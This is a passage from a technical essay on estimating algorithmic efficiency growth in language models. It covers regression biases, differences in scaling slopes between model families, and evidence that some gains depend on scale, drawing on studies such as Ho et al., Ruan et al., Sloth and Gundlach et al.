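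The drawback is that this regression leaves out b, which tends to be higher for models with more compute. Larger training runs usually come later, when methods are better, so the regression credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms. The standard formula for omitted-variable bias gives the size of the error:

estimated k = true k + Cov(b, log F) / Var(log F).

Suppose b rises steadily by m a year and otherwise doesn't depend on compute. The formula then becomes

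estimated k = true k + m × d,

where d is the slope from a regression of release date on log compute, or how much later a model tends to appear for each unit of log compute. If the true k is 0.168 and m is 0.297, a d of about 0.175 years is enough to produce the estimate of 0.22. This means that models with ten times the compute came out about five months later on average.

The bias would be much worse if the data set contained only flagship models that all lie on the trend of 5x a year. A unit of log compute would correspond to 1/1.61, or 0.62 years, and the estimated k would be about 0.35. At that value, compute accounts for the entire gain in capability, so estimated efficiency growth is zero. Small models released alongside the flagships reduce the bias because they weaken the correlation between compute and date.

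The narrow interval for k doesn't account for this error, because it reflects how much the slope would vary in another sample of similar models, which would have the same bias. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that pooling all models probably makes k too high, and they present the result as accepting more bias in exchange for less noise.

### What happens when the regression includes the date

The obvious remedy is to add release date to the regression, so that it estimates the return to compute and the yearly rise in b together:

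C = k log F + m × (date − first date) + error.

Ho and colleagues fitted this version by ordinary least squares. They estimated that m was 0.37 a year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46) and that efficiency grew about 20x a year (interval 7x to 40x). These central estimates imply a k of about 0.12.

Including the date removes the bias caused by steady progress over time, but compute and date now have to share the credit. If they rise together, the data contain few cases that separate them. The variance of the estimated k is

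σ² / [n × Var(log F) × (1 − ρ²)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between log compute and date. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. The errors in the two coefficients also tend to offset each other. When the regression gives compute too little credit, it gives the date too much, and both errors raise the estimated rate of efficiency growth.

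With the date in the equation, k depends on comparisons between large and small models released at about the same time, and those models may differ in recipe. If the small ones tend to have better recipes for their size, perhaps because they learned from larger models, the fit underestimates the benefit of extra compute. This bias could explain why this k is below the Llama average, whereas extra noise alone would make k too high as often as too low. Comparing models that share a recipe avoids the bias.

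A regression of this kind can also fail because its formula is wrong. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested a version that fit their language data using only total compute and the date. It gave compute almost no effect and implied that compute requirements halved every one to five months, an efficiency gain of about 5x to 4,000x a year. Its error on language models left out of the fit was 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for their preferred regression.

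They think the formula failed mainly because it treats all uses of compute as equivalent. It predicts the same performance for a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens as for a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. In their data, the ratio of parameters to training data varied by more than five orders of magnitude. The Rosetta Stone regression also uses only total compute, so it could have a milder form of the same problem.

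### The methods agree on the total but not on the split

The results are hard to compare at first because the methods also track different models over time. Besides the capability frontier, Ho and colleagues use a frontier of algorithmic quality, which contains the models with the highest b so far. These may be small models that perform unusually well for their compute.

| How k is estimated | Models followed over time | k | Efficiency growth a year |
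|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three Llama families | Capability frontier | 0.168 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Average of three Llama families | Algorithmic-quality frontier | 0.168 | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| All models, without date | Capability frontier | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) |
| All models, without date | Algorithmic-quality frontier | 0.22 | 3.5x (2.6x to 4.8x) |
| One regression on compute and date | All models | about 0.12 | 20x (7x to 40x) |

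The intervals aren't equivalent either, because those for the Llama average include differences between families and those for the pooled k of 0.22 don't. With the frontier held fixed, the pooled k lowers the estimate from 6x to 2.7x or from 9x to 3.5x, depending on the frontier. Comparing 9x with 2.7x would exaggerate the effect of pooling, because those two estimates also use different frontiers.

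The methods give very similar estimates of how fast capability rises, despite the wide range of rates. The next table assumes that compute grows 5x a year, so its contribution to capability is 1.61 × k. The first two rows follow the capability frontier.

| Method | From compute | From b | Total capability gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, without date | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
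| Regression on compute and date | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The first two totals have to be similar, since both methods divide up the gains of much the same frontier models. The third comes from a separate fit to all models, so its agreement with them is more informative.

The choice of method therefore makes little difference to a forecast of frontier capability if compute keeps growing 5x a year, but it matters more if compute growth slows. With no growth in compute, capability would rise by 0.21, 0.30 or 0.37 a year, depending on the method.

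The estimated rate of efficiency progress matters most for forecasts of how soon a given capability becomes cheap to train. At 2.7x a year, the compute requirement takes 4.6 years to fall by a factor of 100, compared with 2.6 years at 6x and 1.5 years at 20x. A regulator who uses a compute threshold to identify dangerous models would reach very different conclusions about how long the threshold will remain useful, depending on which rate they assumed.

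### Comparing models without estimating k

A more direct approach is to find later models that match an earlier model's capability using less compute. Ho and colleagues did this within narrow bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the first model to reach it and kept each later model that used less compute than any earlier model in the band. They fitted a trend if at least three models qualified.

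This effectively fits each level of capability separately, so the results are unstable. The ten bands give rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300x, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which shares two-thirds of its range, gives 10x. The average across bands also depends heavily on how it is calculated, with an ordinary mean of 79x and a geometric mean of 15x.

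They also estimated how much capability rose each year among models with similar compute. The median across compute levels was about 0.4 units a year, not far from the 0.3 in the main analysis, though individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. They treat both exercises as rough checks and are somewhat more confident in the estimate based on families.

### Averaging k, averaging rates, or partial pooling

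The same three Llama families support several central estimates, depending on when the analyst takes the average:

| Way of combining the families | Efficiency growth a year |
|---|---|
| Median of the three rates | 5x |
| Average k, then calculate the rate | 6x |
| Geometric mean of the three rates | 7x |
| Ordinary mean of the three rates | 10x |

The last three always come in this order unless all the k values are equal. Because the formula for the rate contains 1/k, a low k raises the average rate by more than an equally distant high k lowers it. Taking the ordinary mean of the growth factors, instead of their logarithms, gives the low k even more influence.

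If the families share one true k and their estimates differ only because of noise, averaging k is the better choice because errors in opposite directions cancel before the formula magnifies them. As with growth rates, more precise estimates should get more weight. If k differs between recipes, the average does not describe any particular recipe.

A hierarchical model lies between these two cases. Suppose each family's k has a standard error of 0.03, an invented figure. The three values have a standard deviation of 0.042, so subtracting the noise variance leaves a tau of about 0.029. The shrinkage rule then gives each family's own k a weight of 0.48. With c and f as before, the results are:

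| Family | Own k | Rate from own k | Partially pooled k | Rate from partially pooled k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 4.7x | 0.173 | 5.4x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5x | 0.183 | 4.5x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 23x | 0.144 | 10x |

Partial pooling cuts the highest rate by more than half and leaves the other two within about 1x of their unpooled estimates. The true k for a new recipe is still uncertain after pooling, because it could lie anywhere in the distribution of families, whose centre is also uncertain. Under the same assumptions, the 90% interval for a new recipe's k is about 0.105 to 0.23, which corresponds to efficiency growth of 46x to 2.4x a year.

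A forecaster who uses such a model should report the median rate and an interval, but not the mean. If k has a normal distribution, values just above zero imply almost unlimited savings, and they are common enough to make the mean infinite. Giving log k a normal distribution keeps k positive, but the mean is still infinite.

### Combining estimates from different sources

Analysts who need one figure for efficiency growth also have to combine estimates from different methods and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled all the resampled estimates from the ten statistical models that predicted best in their tests into one distribution. The median halving time was 7.8 months, close to the 8.4 months from their preferred model, but the 95% interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. This is equivalent to yearly efficiency growth of 1.6x to about 250x, compared with 1.8x to 6.4x for the preferred model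 alone. Much of the uncertainty about fast progress therefore came from the choice of statistical model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines estimates from several studies. The paper asks whether AI systems that carry out AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this requires efficiency to grow faster than research input, which the paper puts at 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.4x. The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates:

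| What the estimate measures | Rate (natural log) | Growth a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 3.2x | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1x | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5x | |

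Tadepalli gives the first estimate the most weight because the goal is to find how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, which depends on the compute needed to use models, not to train them. But that estimate relies on the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, so Tadepalli adds the three training estimates as a check. The second and third rows are the 2024 language estimate and Erdil and Besiroglu's vision estimate described above.

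The average is only slightly above the threshold of 0.86, so the conclusion depends on how the estimates are combined. Equal weights would lower the average to 0.79. Keeping the original weights but averaging the logarithms of the four rates would give 0.71, also below the threshold, because the very low fourth estimate would have more influence. That estimate excludes most of the gains that its source found, and leaving it out would raise the average to 1.08.

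Tadepalli averages the rates themselves because a method based on their logarithms would also weight each source by its precision. The fourth estimate has no published interval, so Tadepalli borrows one from the 2024 language estimate, and under the logarithm-based method that borrowed interval would affect the weights.

The paper's 95% range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5x to 7.5x a year. This is probably too narrow, because its width is based on the average uncertainty reported within each source and ignores disagreement between sources. The range excludes one of the four estimates, 0.09, by a large margin. On the log scale used for the range, the weighted standard deviation between the four rates is 0.93, compared with an assumed uncertainty of 0.40. A hierarchical model would include both the uncertainty within sources and the disagreement between them. But it would still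 treat the four estimates as measurements of related quantities, which is questionable when they cover different tasks, periods and uses of compute.

The width matters because the efficiency rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the paper's simulations. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of all simulations, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

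The Rosetta Stone rate of 6x a year isn't among the four estimates. Tadepalli uses that study only to check a different input, the share of capability growth that comes from software. The study's figure for this share is 0.30 out of 0.57, or about 52%. The share depends much less on k than the efficiency rate does. Across the three methods compared above, the share ranges from about 37% to 66%, while the yearly efficiency rate ranges from 2.7x to 20x.

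## Do families differ in efficiency level, or also in what extra compute buys?

The efficiency estimates above depend on k, the return to compute, which Ho and colleagues averaged over three Llama families. That average is a good guide to other families only if extra compute buys them about the same amount of capability. There are two candidate models:

- shared return to compute: C = k log F + b_f
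- separate returns to compute: C = k_f log F + b_f.

If k differs, one recipe's advantage over another changes with scale, so a comparison of small models is a poor guide to large ones.

### Each family has its own line

Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of that variation. The first, which they interpret as general capability, captured nearly 80%.

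Their "observational scaling law" uses these combinations as a link between compute and performance:

S = θ_f log F + ν_f

B = γ · S

E = σ(β · S + α).

S is the short list of capabilities, B is a model's result on a standard benchmark, E is its score on some harder task, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only θ and ν have the subscript f, so families differ only in how they turn compute into capability. Each family has its own slope, θ_f, as well as its own level. Ruan and colleagues call this a difference in efficiency, which makes the model sound as if it had a common slope.

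Their fitted lines for general capability show how much the slopes vary:

| Family | Capability gained per tenfold increase in compute | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Llama | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| StarCoder | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 0.17 | 0.95 |
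| XGLM | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| OPT | 0.13 | 0.98 |

The high R² values show that a straight line fits well within each family, but they aren't evidence that the lines are parallel. The twelve slopes have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.15, or 53% of the mean. Noise in the individual fits is too small to explain this spread. For example, Qwen 1.5 and OPT each have at least seven sizes, and their slopes differ by 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.04. However, most of the flatter families also used less compute, so part of the variation may be due to scale.

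Qwen 1.5's efficiency advantage over Falcon grows with training compute because the two families have different slopes. According to their fitted lines, Qwen 1.5 needs 1.4 times less compute than Falcon to match a Falcon model trained with 10^22 FLOP. The advantage is 2.9 times at 10^23 FLOP and 6.2 times at 10^24. Both families have models across this range, so the increase doesn't come from extrapolation. A model with a common slope would give the same ratio at all three compute levels.

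Ruan and colleagues use the same kind of conversion. They work out how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model's capability, and call the result its Llama-2-equivalent FLOP. If they had used a reference family with a flatter line, the same gap in capability would correspond to a larger ratio of compute.

### What the held-out tests examine

Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. Their usual cut-off was the training compute of Llama 2 7B, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. They compared their method with a pooled model that predicts each task directly from training compute, using one curve for all families. The next table gives the typical error on four tasks that earlier researchers had considered hard to predict from small models. The errors are the square roots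 of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points. For the two arithmetic tasks, the cut-off was a quarter of the usual one.

| Task | Pooled curve in compute | Observational scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves extrapolated well to these models too.

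The results are strong evidence against pooling families by raw compute. But they don't test whether families need their own slopes, because the observational predictions don't use the compute equation. These predictions start from the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so someone must already have trained and tested the model, but its compute can be secret. On AgentBench, a set of tasks in which models act as agents, the method predicted the held-out scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a typical error of 1.5 points.

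A forecaster predicting a future model's performance needs the compute equation, and therefore θ_f and ν_f. Ruan and colleagues point out that most open families have only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit. They also assume that efficiency is constant within each family, which may not be true.

### Sloth: shared slopes and separate levels

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, address this shortage of data by sharing the slopes. Their model, whose name is short for "skills scaling laws", assumes that a few latent skills determine performance on all benchmarks. "Latent" means that nobody measures the skills directly, so the fit infers them from the pattern of scores. For family f and skill k,

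skill_fk = α_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 log N log D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The expected score on benchmark j is

γ_j + (1 − γ_j) × σ_j(b_j + sum over skills of Λ_jk × skill_fk).

Here γ_j is the score from guessing, b_j sets how easy the benchmark is, and Λ_jk is how much the benchmark depends on skill k. The curve σ_j is either a standard S-shape or a flexible rising curve fitted separately to each benchmark.

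Only α_fk varies by family, and it captures everything that makes a family's recipe better or worse, such as data quality. With three skills, a new family adds three parameters, however many benchmarks there are. For 12 benchmarks and 30 families, the simple version of Sloth has 159 parameters. A model that uses compute to predict each benchmark separately, with a level for each family and a slope shared across families, has 396. Sloth would have 420 if each family had its own slopes.

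The last term in the skill equation is important for the question of slopes. If a family trains all its sizes on D tokens, each unit of log N adds

β_k1 + β_k3 log D

to the skill. A family that uses more data can therefore have a steeper line even though every β is shared. Maia Polo and colleagues added the term because they saw this pattern in the data. Pythia, which used a small dataset, improved very little with size on two of the harder benchmarks, while Qwen 2, which used much more data, improved a lot. So some of the variation in the slopes from Ruan and colleagues may be due to the amount of training data, which a forecaster can observe, and not to a hidden property of the family.

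The effect of compute also depends on the skill. In their three-skill version, Maia Polo and colleagues name the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters, and knowledge on both parameters and tokens. In their fit, the best use of 10^21 FLOP is 0.93 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, but 0.16 billion parameters and 1.04 trillion tokens for knowledge. These allocations are the same for all families because the families share the same slopes. But two families that divide the same extra compute differently between parameters and tokens can gain different amounts on the same benchmark.

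### Predicting a larger model from one or two small ones

To predict the scores of a larger model in a new family, Sloth estimates the shared parameters from all the other families and whatever small models of the new family are available. The scores of those small models determine the new family's α values. The analyst then enters the larger model's planned parameter and token counts to get its expected scores.

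Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face ran. They held out one family at a time, keeping only its smallest model for the fit. To prevent leaks, they also removed the family's instruction-tuned version when they tested the base version, and vice versa. Sloth's average error was often lower than the alternatives'. In a second test, they kept the two smallest models of each family so they could fit a separate slope for the family.

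Results for the Yi 1.5 family, which has models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, show the effect of each choice. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks of the first leaderboard.

| Method | What the family has of its own | One model observed | Two models observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, fully pooled | Nothing | 11.0 | – |
| Compute, shared slope | Level | 2.3 | – |
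| Compute, separate slope | Level and slope | – | 6.5 |
| Parameters and tokens, shared slopes | Level | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sloth with two skills | Level | 2.2 | 2.1 |

A separate level removed most of the pooled model's error. When two models were available, the methods with shared slopes predicted the 34-billion-parameter model much better than the one with a separate slope. (The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first also includes predictions for the 9-billion-parameter model.)

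A separate slope predicts the large model poorly here because the two small models are close together in size. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 34 billion parameters is 3.3 times as long as the step from 6 to 9 billion, so extending a line through the two small models magnifies their errors. If each has a typical error of e, the prediction is off by about 5.4e, not counting any irregularity in the large model.

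This wasn't unique to Yi. In the test with two observed models, Sloth with two skills had a lower error than the model with separate slopes for at least nine of the 15 families. In those families, the error with separate slopes reached 20 points, while Sloth's stayed below 8. However, Sloth also uses tokens and flexible curves, so shared slopes aren't the only possible reason for its advantage. The latent skills probably contributed less, since the version that treats each benchmark separately had errors similar to or only somewhat higher than Sloth's.

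Sloth doesn't always predict better, even compared with complete pooling. For one family with one observed model, the error was 2.6 points for the pooled line and 7.6 for Sloth with three skills. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth without family parameters predicted about as well as the full version.

Sharing slopes introduces a different kind of error, which grows with the distance of the forecast:

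error in predicted capability = (shared slope − family's slope) × log10(target compute / observed compute).

Llama 2 70B used ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B. Llama 2's slope is 0.52, while the average for the other eleven families in the first table is 0.27. A forecast for the 70B model that started from the 7B model and used that average would be 0.25 too low, which is what Llama 2 gains from tripling its compute. Sloth may do better because it takes the amount of data into account.

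A similar idea underlies Choshen and colleagues' finding that one model from a new family, plus estimates borrowed from other families, can be enough for a prediction. They claim only that differences in how families scale are often small enough for the borrowed estimates to be useful. Both methods still need at least one model from the new family, because its efficiency level can't be borrowed.

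### A much larger spread on a public leaderboard

At first sight, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, find far more variation in slopes than these results suggest. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each observation is one model's score on one of six benchmarks, and the equation is

score = μ + β x + sum of (u + v x) + error,

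where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters. The sum runs over four groupings and their combinations: the model's architecture and generation, the benchmark, the contributor who submitted it, and the type of deployment, such as a chat model or a merger of several models. Each group has its own deviation from the average level, u, and from the average slope, v.

The squared average slope is 1.12 times the total variance of the slope deviations, so their standard deviation is 1/√1.12, or 94%, of the average slope. If the deviations are normally distributed, about one in seven combinations of architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment would have a negative slope, meaning that larger models score lower. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a single average scaling law would be misleading.

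But differences between model families account for less than half of this variation. The table divides the variation by source and converts each share into a standard deviation relative to the average slope.

| Source of variation | Share of slope variance | Standard deviation, relative to the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30% | 52% |
| Contributor | 17% | 39% |
| Architecture and generation | 13% | 34% |
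| Deployment | 3% | 16% |
| Combinations of these | 37% | 57% |
| Total | 100% | 94% |

Architecture and generation come closest to what this field usually calls a model family, and their standard deviation is 34%. The standard deviation is 53% of the mean for the slopes from Ruan and colleagues and 25% for the three Llama values of k, though both figures include some noise. Counting every combination that involves architecture would raise the 34% to 59%, but Hardy and colleagues advise caution with the combinations because many have few or no models.

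Differences between benchmarks are the largest single source of variation, and they reflect the tests rather than the models. Size strongly affects scores on some benchmarks and has little effect on others. Averaging over all six benchmarks reduces the total standard deviation from 94% to about 71% of the average slope.

The contributor's share is harder to interpret. A contributor is in practice a Hugging Face account, and many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Differences between accounts can reflect data, training methods or the habit of submitting only certain kinds of models. Hardy and colleagues treat contributors as a stand-in for such unobserved differences and warn against a causal interpretation. If a family meant a shared training recipe, some of this variation would count as a difference between families, but it doesn't show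 how the original developers' models respond to more pre-training.

The slope is also measured against parameters rather than compute. If a family trains every size on the same number of tokens, a model with ten times the parameters uses ten times the compute, so the slope is the same against either. If the family increases tokens in proportion to parameters, that model uses 100 times the compute. Suppose two families both gain 0.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. The family that keeps tokens fixed gains 0.3 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the other gains 0.6. So slopes against parameters can differ by a factor of two even if both families gain equally from compute.

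In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimate a general ability that underlies all six benchmarks, and report that its slope has a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate this figure by repeating the analysis with different samples of test questions, so it shows that the average slope hardly depends on which questions the benchmarks contain. It isn't evidence that families share a slope once the benchmark noise is removed, because it would be just as high if every family had its own stable slope.

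### A detectable difference may matter little, until the forecast goes far

Ding's study of older machine-learning methods compares shared and free slopes more directly, because its two fits differ only in whether the datasets share an exponent. Free exponents fitted detectably better, but the gain was small for most methods. Ding varied the number of training examples, not compute, so the result is only an analogy for language models.

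The slopes in Ruan and colleagues' data differ between families by much more than noise, yet Sloth predicts well with coefficients shared across families. Both can be true if the differences are real but one or two models are too few to estimate them, or if the differences mostly reflect the amount of training data.

A shared exponent that fits the existing data only slightly worse can still cause large errors in extrapolation. Suppose two families have error rates that fall as power laws, with exponents that differ by 0.05, and the two curves meet at the largest existing model. The predicted errors differ by 12% at ten times that scale and by 41% at 1,000 times. A shared exponent is therefore safer for predicting the next size in a family than for predicting models several generations ahead.

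### Why a slope in compute isn't a rate over time

These slopes don't measure growth over time, because the models in a family usually come out at about the same time. As in the earlier split of capability gains, a developer's yearly progress is its k times its yearly growth in log compute, plus the yearly rise in its b.

For example, suppose developer A has a k of 0.20 and increases its compute 3x a year, while developer B has a k of 0.12 and increases its compute 10x a year. Compute adds 0.22 a year to A's capability and 0.28 to B's. If b rises equally fast for both, B progresses faster despite its lower k. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that a developer has a high k, since rapid growth in compute or fast improvements in its recipe could also explain it.

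The slope can also change when a developer adopts a new recipe. In the lines fitted by Ruan and colleagues, it rose from 0.38 for Llama to 0.52 for Llama 2, and from 0.32 for Qwen to 0.43 for Qwen 1.5. The lines cross at about 10^23 FLOP for the Llama pair and 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the Qwen pair, and the newer recipe is ahead only above the crossing point. These results don't establish a general trend towards steeper slopes. On Ho and colleagues' scale, k also rose slightly from Llama to Llama 2, but it was much lower for Llama 3.1.

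The results support giving each family its own level in a trend forecast, even when data are available for only one recent model. If a family has two or three sizes, its slope estimate should start from the average slope of other families, adjusted for the amount of training data where possible. Under the same shrinkage rule, a family with many well-spaced sizes keeps most of its own slope.

The forecast interval still has to allow for differences between families' slopes. Suppose k averages 0.168 and varies between families by 34%, as slopes do between architectures in Hardy and colleagues' analysis. If compute grows 5x a year for three years, it adds an average of 0.81 to capability, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between families. This standard deviation equals about half a year of progress at the frontier. If compute grew 4x a year instead, the average would fall by only 0.11.

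## Can scale or selection look like a difference between families?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency can show one developer improving faster than another even if both discover new methods at the same pace. Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so a developer that scales up faster benefits more from them. Developers also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, and a regression on compute and date does not account for that choice.

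### How one improvement can keep growing

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of training compute F:

reducible loss = A × F^(−α).

A larger exponent α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose a developer replaces recipe 1 with recipe 2. Recipe 1 matches a model trained with recipe 2 and compute F when its own compute F1 satisfies

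A1 × F1^(−α1) = A2 × F^(−α2).

Solving for F1 and dividing by F gives the efficiency gain:

gain = F1 / F = (A1 / A2)^(1/α1) × F^(α2/α1 − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. But if α1 is 0.05 and α2 is 0.06, F has an exponent of 0.2, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

Suppose two developers adopt recipe 2 on the same day and never improve it. One increases its training compute 3x a year and the other 10x. Measured against recipe 1, the first developer's efficiency grows 1.25x a year and the second's 1.6x. After five years, the first seems to have become 3 times as efficient and the second 10 times, although both still use the same recipe.

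The same error can arise with the equation C = k log F + b. Suppose k is 0.20 for the old recipe and 0.24 for the new one. An analyst who keeps using 0.20 will find that b rises by 0.04 for each unit of log compute, which again gives apparent efficiency growth of 1.25x and 1.6x a year for the two developers. With the correct k of 0.24, b stays constant for both. If the analyst's k is too high, the developer that scales faster seems to fall behind.

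### What the experiments found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such effects. They wanted to know which inventions could explain the 2024 estimate for language models, which implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which replaced one modern component at a time with an older one in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most components mattered little. A newer method of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by less than 5%. The largest gains, from a better optimiser and from normalising signals at a different point in the network, were just under 2x.

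The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four components predicted a combined gain of about 3.4x, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original. Counting the inventions each developer has adopted would therefore exaggerate the differences between developers.

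Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similarly small gain for a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5x, compared with 10–50x for the Transformer architecture at large scale. But Josephson relied partly on a literature review to decide which improvements need large scale, because the team didn't run the same tests at several sizes.

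Gundlach and colleagues did vary model size, training Transformers with up to 29 million parameters alongside the older LSTM architecture. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017 components and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, but its advantage over the older Transformer by only about 1.1.

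Gundlach and colleagues found another scale-dependent gain in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally, and used this rule to train Chinchilla. Assuming Hoffmann's scaling law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule, which gives about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and 7.3x at 10^23. A developer that switched at 10^20 FLOP and then scaled to 10^23 would seem to become about six times as efficient without any further change to its methods.

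The first version of the paper accounts for a total gain of 6,930x at the compute scale of 2023. The changes from LSTM to Transformer and from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's together contribute 2,700x, or 89% of the total on a log scale. At 10^15 FLOP, the gain over the LSTM was only about 6x. A revised version with new fits lowers the 2023 total to 3,360x but still attributes most of it to the same two changes.

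Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the estimated gain over the LSTM is 21,400x for models that follow the growth in frontier compute, but 155x if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the 155x gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers.

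The measured pace also depends on the recipe used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its growth rate is zero against dense Transformers because it is always about twice as efficient as they are. Comparing two developers' recipes directly at equal compute is therefore safer than comparing both with an old baseline.

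The effect would be moderate for the differences in compute growth described earlier. Suppose all developers used identical Transformer recipes, but those in China increased training compute 2.9x a year and those elsewhere 4.8x. With the fitted exponents and the LSTM as the baseline, the annual growth factor for measured efficiency would be about 1.2 times as large outside China, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 in four years. This would matter in a comparison of families, but it is much smaller than the disagreement between methods of estimating efficiency growth, whose results ranged from 2.7x to 20x a year.

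### How far the results extend

The main weakness of the scaling experiments is their small size. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that they used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions cover models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP. The relationship between gains and scale may change between those scales.

Gundlach and colleagues test how much the extrapolation depends on the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. When they vary this difference by 25% in either direction but keep the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranges from 485x to about 36,000x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year over eleven years. If they change the exponents without fixing the loss within the measured range, the total gain ranges from 17 to 2.2 million times. The exponents' 95% intervals are at most ±0.001, but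 they don't cover tuning errors or changes in the trend at larger scales.

Poor settings could also have held back the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each architecture and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version, but little earlier work on scaling LSTMs exists to guide such choices. They cite mixed evidence from other studies. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several architectures, including one that combined LSTM and Transformer parts.

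Ho accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of the measured progress, but he doubts that it explains all of it. When he wrote in early 2026, capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause of that rise.

Steven Byrnes relies more heavily on the paper in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he says he isn't an expert on the subject. He argues that the 2024 estimate mostly reflects the growing benefit of two old changes, and guesses that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to about 10x, or 30% a year. A commenter, who listed many innovations from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested six of more than 40 innovations. One of the paper's authors replied that it covers only the period up to mid-2023. This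 answers the objection to the paper but leaves open how much later progress depends on scale.

Another commenter pointed out that the 2024 estimate includes many models released at different dates after 2018 and trained with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute, the regression should in principle find no progress. But the commenter acknowledged that compute and date are so strongly correlated in the data that the result is very noisy. Byrnes agrees that later models are much better for the same compute, so the dispute is only about how much better they are.

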